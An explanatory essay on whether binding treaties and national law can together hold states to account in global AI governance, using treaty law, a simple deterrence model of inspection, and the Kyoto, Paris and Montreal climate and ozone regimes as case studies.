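# Binding Treaties and National Law in Global AI Governance: Can the Two Together Hold States to Account?

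## What treaties and national measures do, and what mutual accountability requires

Global AI governance is the set of laws, agreements, standards and institutions that governments and others use to try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. No single organisation runs it. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) describes a patchwork of national policies, summit declarations, company commitments and one binding treaty, most of it voluntary and hard to enforce.

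States can add to this patchwork in two ways. In a top-down treaty, they agree on common obligations that each state must then meet. In a bottom-up national measure, a state adopts a law, regulation, pledge or trade control on its own authority, with or without a treaty. Calls in 2026 to slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, have made the choice more pressing, because a government that restrains its own companies wants to know that its rivals are restraining theirs. Such a government needs mutual accountability, an arrangement in which each state can learn what the others do, judge it against an agreed standard and penalize breaches.

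National law alone has trouble supplying that. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists three reasons researchers give for going beyond domestic rules. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require cooperation. Harm from AI crosses borders. And states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety to keep up.

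A different weakness of treaties is that they bind governments, while companies do most AI research and development, including most work on the leading models (Schiff, 2026, *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*). A treaty normally reaches those companies through national law, so its effect depends on what each state does at home.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), concluded in 1969, sets out the rules for making treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A "convention", a "protocol" and an "agreement" can therefore all be treaties, but a summit declaration that creates no legal obligations is not one.

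Negotiators first agree on a text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless they choose another rule by the same majority. Adoption does not yet oblige any state to carry out the treaty.

Signature comes next. It usually does not bind a state to the treaty, though newspapers often report it as the moment of commitment. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a guide for officials, explains that most multilateral treaties provide for signature subject to ratification, so a state that signs is only declaring that it intends to consent later. Until it ratifies or makes clear that it will not, however, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that signed a treaty capping large AI training runs, then rushed through an enormous run before the cap took effect, would be open to complaint on this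 ground.

Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a formal instrument, and the state deposits it with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General, who holds more than 550 multilateral treaties. The national parliament may have to vote first, but that vote does not bind the state internationally. The gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws they will need. Ratification generally has no deadline, so a state can sign a treaty and never ratify it. A state that did not sign can usually join later in one step, by accession.

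The treaty then enters into force when the condition set in its text is met, commonly a certain number of ratifications. If the text sets none, every negotiating state must consent to be bound. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and may not use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform (Article 27). A state that stays out has no obligations under it without its consent (Article 34), which matters a good deal when a handful of countries host most of the leading AI developers.

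A state can withdraw from a treaty under the treaty's own terms. If the treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

The default remedies for a material breach of a treaty are limited to releasing the injured states from their own promises. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-sided treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a multilateral treaty, the remaining parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position, a rule that suits arms control. Fines, trade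 penalties and inspections are available only if an agreement provides for them or states have some other lawful basis.

### From the state's duty to the company's

Implementing legislation is the domestic law by which a state makes a treaty duty binding on its own companies and agencies. Suppose a treaty obliged each party to prevent any training run above an agreed amount of compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP) unless a safety review had cleared it. To bind developers, a legislature would have to define which runs count, require a licence or notification, empower a regulator to enter data centres and demand records, and set penalties. Two states with identical statutes could still differ greatly in practice if only one hired engineers to carry out inspections.

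The United States shows how far apart the international and domestic steps can lie. As Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, explains for Congress, what American law calls a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate before the president can ratify it. Many treaty provisions are also "non-self-executing". They bind the United States towards other countries, but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes implementing legislation. Presidents also conclude executive agreements without the Senate's consent, and non-binding instruments that create political expectations only. (The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention itself, though its courts and executive generally treat it as a guide to customary law, the rules that bind states through consistent practice.)

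Congress can also undo the arrangement. According to the American Society of International Law's guide *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a later statute may override a treaty within American law, but the country would then be in breach of its obligations to its treaty partners. Courts try to interpret the statute and the treaty consistently to avoid that result.

Some governments fall short because they lack capacity. The United Nations handbook quotes the Secretary-General's complaint in 2000 that many countries lack the expertise and resources to take full part in treaties, especially when a treaty calls for new national legislation.

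### Why most regimes are mixtures

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" describe where an obligation starts, and a single agreement can contain both kinds. The UN protocol on children in armed conflict, adopted in 2000, is a binding treaty, but each state that joins must deposit a declaration that sets the minimum age at which it will accept volunteers into its armed forces and describes its safeguards against forced recruitment. The state chooses the age, within the treaty's limits, and is then bound by it. The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons instead lets a joining state choose which of the attached protocols to accept, as long as it accepts at least two.

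Larger regimes also combine treaties with national measures. The Paris Agreement, a climate treaty, provides the framework for targets that governments set themselves. In nuclear safeguards, international inspectors check the records of nuclear material that national authorities keep.

Schiff therefore treats centralisation as a spectrum. In Schiff's review, central institutions pool authority and make coordination easier, while dispersed ones are less brittle, harder for one interest to capture and quicker to respond to local needs. For accountability between states, this means identifying the tasks involved and deciding which belong at which level, a more practical question than whether to choose treaty or national law.

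### The four parts of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" is often a loose term of praise for good government.

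Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, apply the idea to relations between states and place more emphasis on standards. They define accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Those holding power to account also need information, and both sides must broadly accept the standards and the authority of whoever applies them as legitimate.

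Together these accounts yield four requirements that can be used to test any regime. It needs a standard defining the conduct the parties owe, information about what they actually did, somebody with recognised authority to judge that conduct against the standard, and a consequence for any breach. The body that judges need not be the one that punishes. Bovens notes that auditors and ombudsmen commonly expose a failure and leave it to a parliament to act. An international inspectorate could likewise report a violation and leave the penalty to member states.

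Transparency provides only the information part of accountability. If an AI company publishes a safety report, or a government discloses how much computing power its laboratories use, outsiders know more, but there may be nobody with the right to question the figures or the duty to act on them. Bovens argues that openness is a precondition of accountability but is not enough for it, because openness need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Verification, in which others check that a report is true and complete, improves the information but does not provide the judgement or the consequence.

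Imposing consequences on a state does not hold it to account unless there is an agreed standard to judge it by. Grant and Keohane therefore exclude unilateral force, even though politicians often describe it as "holding someone accountable". They also exclude the tariff bargaining of the nineteenth century, in which states put real pressure on one another but had not previously accepted any multilateral obligations by which they could be judged. By the same reasoning, a country that cuts off a rival's supply of AI chips for reasons of its own may constrain that rival severely without holding it to account. Signing a treaty is not enough by itself. Grant and Keohane observe that states in the old European balance of power could bind themselves by treaty, but when one state broke a treaty, the injured party had to fall back on self-help.

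This definition is demanding, and very little in world politics seems likely to satisfy it in full. That is a reason to ask which parts of it each regime has and how strong they are, instead of sorting regimes into accountable and unaccountable.

### When compliance pays

A state is held to account after it acts, but expecting to be held to account can change what it does. A simple model shows how much checking is needed to have this effect.

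Consider a state deciding whether to honour an agreement that its rival is honouring. Let R be its payoff if both sides keep to the restraint, T its payoff if it cheats and nobody notices, and P its payoff if it cheats and the others catch and penalise it. Assume that T is larger than R and R larger than P. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

pP + (1 − p)T.

The state does at least as well by complying when R is no smaller than this sum. Rearranging gives the condition

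p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is how much more a state gains from cheating undetected than from honest restraint. The denominator is the difference between its payoff from cheating undetected and its payoff from cheating and being caught.

With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 0, the threshold is 2/5, so p must reach 0.4. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they miss more than half of all violations. If secret cheating becomes more valuable, so that T = 10, the threshold rises to 7/10 and the same inspectors no longer deter it. This is the worry about frontier AI, where a hidden lead might be very valuable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the first defector's gain as central to stability, and favours the form of agreement that would add least to that defector's chance of winning the race. A bigger reduction in the risk of catastrophe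 also lowers the threshold, because it makes mutual restraint more valuable. Raising R from 3 to 4 in the original example halves the threshold to 0.2.

A harsher penalty has a similar effect. If P falls from 0 to −5, with R and T at their original values, the threshold is again 0.2. But if discovery has no consequences, P equals T. Cheating then yields 5 whether or not anyone notices, so in the model even certain detection deters nobody.

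Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this logic to a mutual pause between a leading AI power and a follower. Gan's illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for joint restraint, 3.2 for a breakout that the rival does not answer, and 1.0 for getting caught and falling back into an open race. With these payoffs, deterring a breakout requires a detection chance of about 32 percent (0.7/2.2). That level of detection would not make the pause safe, because a state that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that doubts its rival's rationality, or thinks its rival values victory more than Gan assumes, would want a much better chance of catching it.

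### Checking at two levels

Treaties and national law can each help detect breaches. Suppose a company is considering breaking a rule that implements a treaty, and assume for simplicity that the company faces the same payoffs as the state above. A national regulator would have a 0.5 chance of catching the breach, and an international inspector, working independently, would have a 0.3 chance. The chance that both miss it is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the chance that at least one catches it is 0.65, well above the 0.4 threshold.

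If the state itself is behind the breach, its regulator will not report it. Only the inspector's 0.3 remains, and cheating pays.

| Situation | National regulator | International inspector | Combined chance | Enough if T = 5 (0.4)? | Enough if T = 10 (0.7)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company breach, capable regulator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| Company breach, weak regulator | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 | No | No |
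| Breach by the state itself | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | No | No |

In the middle row, the combined system falls just short of the threshold without any conspiracy, because an understaffed regulator catches only one breach in ten. With an inspector whose detection rate is 0.3, the regulator has to catch roughly one breach in seven for the pair to be adequate.

National regulation does not help against breaches by the state itself, so international measures alone must deter them. That requires either raising detection from 0.3 to 0.4 or increasing the penalty. If detection stays at 0.3, P would have to fall from 0 to about −1.7 before compliance became the better choice for the state. A treaty with mediocre inspection could therefore still restrain governments if the penalty for getting caught were severe enough. One example is a market-access penalty, meaning a loss of trade, finance or supplies imposed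 on a state that breaks or stays outside an agreement.

The figure of 0.65 also assumes that the inspector and the regulator detect breaches independently. If the inspector works mainly from the regulator's files, the two will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, where the inspector finds only breaches that the regulator has already found, the combined chance of detection is 0.5 and the international inspection adds nothing to it.

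### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats compliance as a single decision, but states deal with each other repeatedly, and one caught cheating may also lose later cooperation. Suppose it loses two further rounds of mutual restraint, worth 3 each. Compliance is then worth 9, undetected cheating 11 and detected cheating 0, and the threshold drops from 0.4 to 2/11, or about 0.18. Reputation also lowers the threshold if other countries become reluctant to deal with a known violator. But both effects depend on the cheating state still needing partners later, and a state that expected a secret AI project to give it lasting dominance would not expect to need them.

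Detection helps only if it comes early enough to act on, and Gan argues that this window shrinks during a pause, because computing power keeps growing and a secret project would catch up faster. In Gan's example, the leader has 12 months to respond at the start and 5.74 months two years later. Over the same period, the chance that a given monitoring effort detects cheating in time falls from 32 percent to about 17 percent. Stronger monitoring could make up the difference, but by month 24 it would cost each state more than it gains from the agreement, so neither would pay for it. Gan stresses that the numbers are assumptions, and halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement by about a year. The threat of a response must also be believable. In the example it is, because the injured state gets a payoff of 1.0 by resuming development and 0.6 by continuing to wait. If those figures were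 reversed, a state that cheated could expect no response even if it were caught.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) raises a deeper objection: T may not exceed R at all. It argues that a race to superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every cognitive task, risks war, loss of control over the system and the collapse of democratic checks at home. A state confident that its rival would hold back would therefore prefer to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is always tempting. Verification would then need to reassure states more than deter them, and it could do so even if it were far from perfect.

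Reassurance between states depends on how governments judge the dangers, and it can easily fail. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a state sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and a 20 percent chance that a rival will build one if it abstains. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Inspection that brought the second estimate below 10 percent would reverse the decision, but inspection can reveal military secrets as well as violations. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect the trade-off to be milder for superintelligence, because the largest projects would be visible and separable from ordinary AI, but they concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many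 sites.

Finally, the model assumes that other states accept every detected breach as proven. But the accused state may dispute the evidence, blame a rogue company or claim that the rule meant something else. If the two-level system has a 0.65 chance of detecting a breach but other states accept the finding only half the time, the chance of a consequence is about 0.33, which is back below the threshold. False alarms also do damage, because a state that expects punishment for things it did not do has less reason to comply. Disputes over findings call for a body whose decisions the parties have agreed in advance to accept, since better sensors and more inspectors will not settle them.

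## Climate and ozone: binding targets compared with national pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for greenhouse gas emissions, and a standing body could declare a party in breach and apply a penalty fixed in advance. The United States never joined, however, and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead let each country choose its own target. Yet the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has binding targets and every member of the United Nations belongs to it, so binding targets alone cannot explain Kyoto's membership problems.

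### Kyoto's targets and its enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol grew out of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty with general aims but no binding limits on emissions. Under the protocol, 37 industrialised countries and the European Community accepted limits for 2008–2012 that averaged about 5 percent below 1990 levels. The EU's limit was 8 percent below its 1990 level and Canada's was 6 percent below, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Developing countries, including China, had no limits. Each country with a target received an emissions allowance in tonnes for the five years. It could buy more from countries with allowances to spare, or earn credits by paying for cuts elsewhere.

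Every government with a target had to keep an inventory of its emissions, which teams of foreign experts reviewed. Unresolved problems went to a compliance committee, which had a facilitative branch to help countries in difficulty and an enforcement branch for breaches (UNFCCC, 2005). The enforcement branch could demand a plan for returning to compliance and suspend a country's right to trade allowances. If a country exceeded its limit, its limit for the next period was also reduced by 1.3 times the excess.

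If a country had an allowance of 500 million tonnes and emitted 550 million, the committee would deduct 65 million tonnes from its next allowance, 50 million for the excess and 15 million as a surcharge. But the country would help to negotiate that next allowance. If it secured 565 million tonnes instead of 500 million, the deduction would have no effect, and if it refused a second target, there would be no allowance to deduct from. In the terms of the earlier model, a country that was caught was hardly worse off than one that was not. The penalty was also legally doubtful, because Kyoto required a treaty amendment before any penalty could bind and the parties adopted the rules by an ordinary decision.

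Suspension from trading was more effective. In April 2008 the enforcement branch found Greece's system for compiling its emissions inventory inadequate and suspended the country from trading. Greece fixed the system and regained its rights that November. The branch later suspended Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine over similar failings, and all three had spare allowances they wanted to sell. The committee was thus fairly good at enforcing accounting rules when a country stood to lose from being excluded.

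The Kyoto Protocol's targets never bound the United States, which at the time emitted more than a third of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide. In July 1997, before the final negotiations, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the economy or that set limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but did not submit it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* recounts.

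Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but by 2010 its emissions were well above 1990 levels, and the environment minister estimated that buying enough credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. In December 2011 the government gave the required one year's notice of withdrawal. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the period its emissions target covered, and the protocol's enforcement branch never ruled on Canada's excess emissions.

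Canadian law did not prevent this either. In 2007 the opposition parties, which held a majority in parliament, passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act, which required the government to prepare a plan for meeting the target. The government published plans that openly fell short of the target. An environmental group sued, but the federal courts held that it was for parliament to judge whether the plans were adequate. In 2012 a new parliamentary majority repealed the act. Implementing legislation can remain effective after a government loses enthusiasm for a treaty only if a court or regulator has the power to enforce it.

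From 2005, the EU's emissions trading system required power stations and heavy industry to surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. From 2008, a company that surrendered too few paid a fine of €100 a tonne and still owed the missing allowances, while governments faced no comparable penalty under the Kyoto Protocol.

Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016, *Climate Policy*) found that all 36 countries that fully participated in the Kyoto Protocol complied, though nine had to acquire allowances or credits to do so. But many of the targets were easy to meet. Industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990, so Russia and its neighbours received allowances for emissions they no longer produced. Carbon Market Watch (2013) put the total surplus at over 13 billion tonnes, of which Russia held 5.8 billion and Ukraine 2.6 billion. Full compliance with such targets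 is therefore weak evidence that the treaty changed anything.

Japan and Russia declined targets for the Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created this period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

### Paris and the duty to report

The Paris Agreement moved the binding duties from results to procedure. Each party must prepare a national target, known as a nationally determined contribution, and submit a new one every five years. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving its target, but the agreement does not oblige it to succeed. Each new target should go further than the last, though no international body can reject one for being too weak.

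Under this system, known as pledge and review, each state sets its own target and the others review its progress. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement requires parties to report their emissions and the information needed to track progress towards their targets. International experts examine the reports, and other governments can then ask questions in an open session. Every five years, a global stocktake assesses whether the parties together are on course to meet the agreement's temperature goals. The first stocktake, in 2023, ended with a call for countries to move away from fossil fuels, but it did not rate individual countries.

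Article 15 of the Paris Agreement establishes a committee to oversee compliance and requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case by itself when a party fails to submit a target or a mandatory report. It may then talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, recommend an action plan and publish a finding that the party did not meet its duty. It cannot judge whether a target was ambitious enough or penalise a party for missing it.

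The targets are also hard to compare. For 2035, the EU has promised net emissions between 66.25 and 72.5 percent below 1990 levels, while China has promised a cut of 7 to 10 percent from a peak whose level it did not specify. A reviewer cannot judge which target is more demanding without a forecast of what each economy would have emitted anyway.

National courts have made some of the judgements that the Paris committee cannot. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to later generations, and parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55 percent cut to 65 percent. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that governments have limited discretion over their Paris targets, and that a state which fails to take adequate care may owe reparation to others. The opinion is not binding, but it gives courts a standard to apply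 in countries where citizens can sue their governments over climate policy. Several of the largest emitters do not allow such suits.

### What Paris has delivered

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares national pledges each year with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and pursuing a limit of 1.5°C. Its October 2026 report concluded that the world will exceed 1.5°C. The executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. Over the previous decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

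| Change in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their new pledges | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Needed to keep peak warming below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed to peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100 | −18% | −45% |

Even the procedural duties have been hard to enforce. About 95 percent of parties missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets, and by the 2026 report only around two-thirds of countries had submitted them. Many also missed the end-of-2024 deadline for their first reports under Article 13.

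Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and full delivery of the pledges would lead to 2.6°C, according to the Associated Press account in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). A stricter compliance committee that made every country meet its pledge would therefore reduce projected warming by only 0.2°C, leaving it at least 0.6°C above the 2°C limit. Most of the gap remains because the pledges countries set for themselves are too weak.

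When governments met in Paris in 2015, UNEP expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Later projections have been lower, but it is uncertain how much of the drop is due to the agreement. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimistic forecasts, and some of the year-to-year change in the projections comes from changes in method. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) acknowledged this when it lowered its projection to 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully deliver their pledges. The 2026 figure went back up, partly because of revised emissions data and partly because the United States had left the agreement.

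American participation in the Paris Agreement has depended on who is president. Barack Obama joined in 2016 without a Senate vote, Donald Trump left in 2020, and Joe Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump gave notice of withdrawal again on 27 January 2025, and it took effect exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025). E&E News' *So long, Paris* (2026) quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that the agreement had wasted taxpayers' money and stifled growth. The country will also leave the UNFCCC, the parent treaty, on 27 February 2027, according to a further United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026).

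That second exit will make a return harder. Only parties to the UNFCCC can join Paris, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) points out, so a future president would first have to bring the country back into the UNFCCC. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than those of any other country, as electricity demand grew and coal power rebounded. Paris sets no penalty for rising emissions, and as a non-party the United States no longer has to report under it.

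### A laboratory test of pledge and review

Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement, but experimenters can run a similar game with and without a review. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) did this in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in 39 groups of five.

Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the five players. The black chips stood for cheap ways of cutting emissions and the red chips for expensive ones. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" cost every player €20. Above 50, the chance of catastrophe fell steadily to zero at 100. Since a group had only 25 black chips, it could not reduce the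 danger without contributing red ones.

Above the threshold, each additional chip cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. This was worth €0.40 to each player on average, or €0.45 including the ordinary return. A player who contributed a red chip therefore gave up €1 to gain €0.45, while the group as a whole gained €2.25. Each player did better by holding back, even though they would all have done best if everyone contributed.

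The players first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. They then announced non-binding individual pledges and contributed in two stages, with every choice visible to the others. Some groups played without a review. In the others, players graded one another on the German school scale from 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect payoffs.

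In every version, the average pledge fell below the target and the average contribution fell below the pledge. Reviews raised targets and pledges but had little effect on contributions. The review at the end did best, with average contributions 19 percent higher than without a review, which reduced the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. That would be a valuable improvement, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.112). With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect or produced one by chance.

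Players' contributions depended more on what they expected from one another than on what they had pledged. In Barrett and Dannenberg's regression, a player who expected one more chip from each of the others contributed about 0.77 of a chip more, while a player who had pledged one more chip contributed about 0.31 of a chip more. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had almost no free riders, meaning players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 6 groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had an average of 1.66 free riders. Free riders gave little themselves, and players who had been willing to cooperate cut their own contributions once they saw this.

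Conditions in the game were in some ways more favourable to pledge and review than those governments face, because there were only five players and everyone saw exactly what everyone else contributed, in the same units. But the students were strangers who played the real game once, whereas governments meet every year and must consider voters and trading partners. Laboratory results also differ. In another experiment, which modelled pledge and review as repeated bargaining, the procedure made groups more efficient, apparently because cautious cooperators could test their partners without risk. Barrett and Dannenberg themselves would keep the reviews and add agreements with rewards and penalties.

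### A carbon charge at the border

The EU has added a penalty of this kind by its own law. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism applies to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. After two years of reporting only, the charge has applied to goods imported since January 2026, and importers are due to start buying certificates to cover it in February 2027. The price of a certificate follows what European companies pay to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide. If the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, the EU deducts it.

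A shipment of 1,000 tonnes of steel whose production emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne would face a full charge of €150,000 at a certificate price of €75. If the exporting country had a carbon price of €25, the producer would pay €50,000 to its own government and the importer €100,000 to the EU. With a domestic price of €75, the producer would pay the full €150,000 to its own government. The total is the same in each case, so the exporting government gains revenue by pricing carbon itself, and its exporters lose nothing in the European market.

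The charge starts small because European producers still receive most of their allowances free, and the EU is phasing out those free allowances by 2034. In 2026 a foreign plant whose emissions match the EU benchmark faces about 2.5 percent of the full amount, or €3,750 on the shipment above. Several trading partners have nevertheless acted on carbon pricing. China extended its emissions trading system to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Turkey passed a law that year to create its own. Both also had domestic reasons, and China had planned its expansion for years, so it is hard to say how much the EU's charge contributed.

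The EU's carbon border charge is an incomplete way of holding states to account. The EU sets the standard, checks the figures and collects the money, a role other countries never agreed to give it. Whether trade law permits the charge is in dispute, and Russia has brought a case at the World Trade Organization. The charge usefully presses other governments to adopt a carbon price, but it does not make them keep their Paris pledges, because it is not tied to those pledges. A country that abandons its target but exports no steel or cement to Europe pays nothing, and one that meets its target through regulation instead of a carbon price gets no deduction.

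### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

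The protocol's rules are easier to tighten than those of most treaties. By consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote, the parties can speed up the schedule for a substance the protocol already covers, and the change binds every party without a new round of ratification. Adding a new group of substances still takes an amendment that each state must ratify.

States carry out the protocol day to day through national law. A 1997 amendment requires each party to license all imports and exports of the controlled substances, which helps customs officers tell legal shipments from smuggled ones. Governments also report their production, imports and exports to the protocol's secretariat every year. A country's reported exports should roughly match the imports reported by the countries that buy from it, so another government's figures may contradict a false trade report.

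The protocol also gave states reasons to join. Parties may not trade in the controlled substances, or in some products that contain them, such as refrigerators, with non-parties. As membership grew, a country outside had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell products containing them. Poorer states received more time to comply and, from 1991, money from a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. China joined that year and India the next, after both had objected to a treaty without such help. Donors agreed on a budget of $965 million for the fund for 2024–2026.

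This market-access penalty on staying out also made leaving expensive. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that Paris and the ozone treaties specify what happens when a state wants to leave, but not any condition that would end the treaties themselves. Montreal has much the same exit clause as Kyoto and Paris, with a year's notice, but no country has used it. The difference is that leaving Montreal would mean losing trade, while Canada lost none when it left Kyoto and the United States lost none when it left Paris.

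Enforcement within the Montreal Protocol has been mild. A committee of ten parties examines suspected breaches and recommends a response to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend a country's rights under the protocol, including the right to trade in controlled substances. In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC use. The parties restricted its CFC exports and made aid depend on progress and better reporting. Russia objected to the restrictions but accepted the aid, and it closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000. Neither the trade pressure nor the aid seems likely to have brought about the closures alone, given how little the Russian government could afford to spend on ozone at the time.

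### The CFC-11 episode

By 2010 every party had reported that it no longer made CFC-11, a gas used mainly to blow insulating foam. The amount in the atmosphere should then have fallen at a steady or increasing rate. In May 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature*, using measurements from a global network of air-sampling stations, that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012. The most likely explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain such a sharp change, which suggested unreported production.

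The global network showed that somebody was emitting CFC-11, and the pattern of concentrations suggested eastern Asia. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma that sample the air many times a day. When the wind came from eastern China, the peaks in CFC-11 were higher than they used to be. The researchers ran weather models backwards to estimate where the gas had come from, and attributed about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to trace the rest.

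In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and staff at 18 of them said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well. China's government disputed the scale of the problem, but it sent inspectors to foam makers across the country, shut illegal production sites, prosecuted offenders and ordered closer monitoring of the plants that make the main raw material. The parties to the Montreal Protocol passed decisions asking for information and action but imposed no trade penalty on China.

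Global emissions of CFC-11 then fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that they dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to their 2008–2012 average. Park and colleagues found in the same year that eastern China's emissions had also returned to their earlier level. However, the region's emissions of two related chemicals had begun to fall one or two years before those of CFC-11, so some illegal production may have stopped before the discovery became public. Enforcement is still the most plausible explanation for much of the fall, but the timing means that other explanations are possible.

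The response to China's CFC-11 emissions is a good example of treaty and national law working together. The Montreal Protocol provided an agreed rule and a forum in which other states could demand an explanation. Scientists outside the Chinese government provided the information, and Chinese inspectors enforced the rule in factories that no foreign body could enter. But the process was slow. Emissions had been rising for about five years when the first paper appeared, and another year passed before anyone published a firm location for the source. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay. An agreement on frontier AI would have much less time if Gan's estimate that a leader has about a year to respond to a secret project is even roughly right.

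### How much depended on the problem

| Part of accountability | Kyoto | Paris | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Binding limits for rich states, some very loose | Targets that each state sets for itself | Common phase-out dates, later for poorer states |
| Information | National inventories and expert review | Reports from nearly all parties and expert review | Production and trade data, with independent air monitoring |
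| Judgement | Enforcement branch | Committee that can rule on missing reports, not on missed targets | Committee of parties, then a decision by the full meeting |
| Consequence | Repayment with a surcharge; suspension from emissions trading | Reputation only | Aid or loss of trading rights for members; trade ban for outsiders |

Of the three agreements, Kyoto had the strongest system for judging compliance and Montreal had the strongest consequences. Paris has the weakest standard and the weakest consequences, but its coverage is wider than that of Kyoto's targets ever was. The comparison makes Montreal look better than it should, because several of its successes relied on features of CFCs that carbon dioxide lacks.

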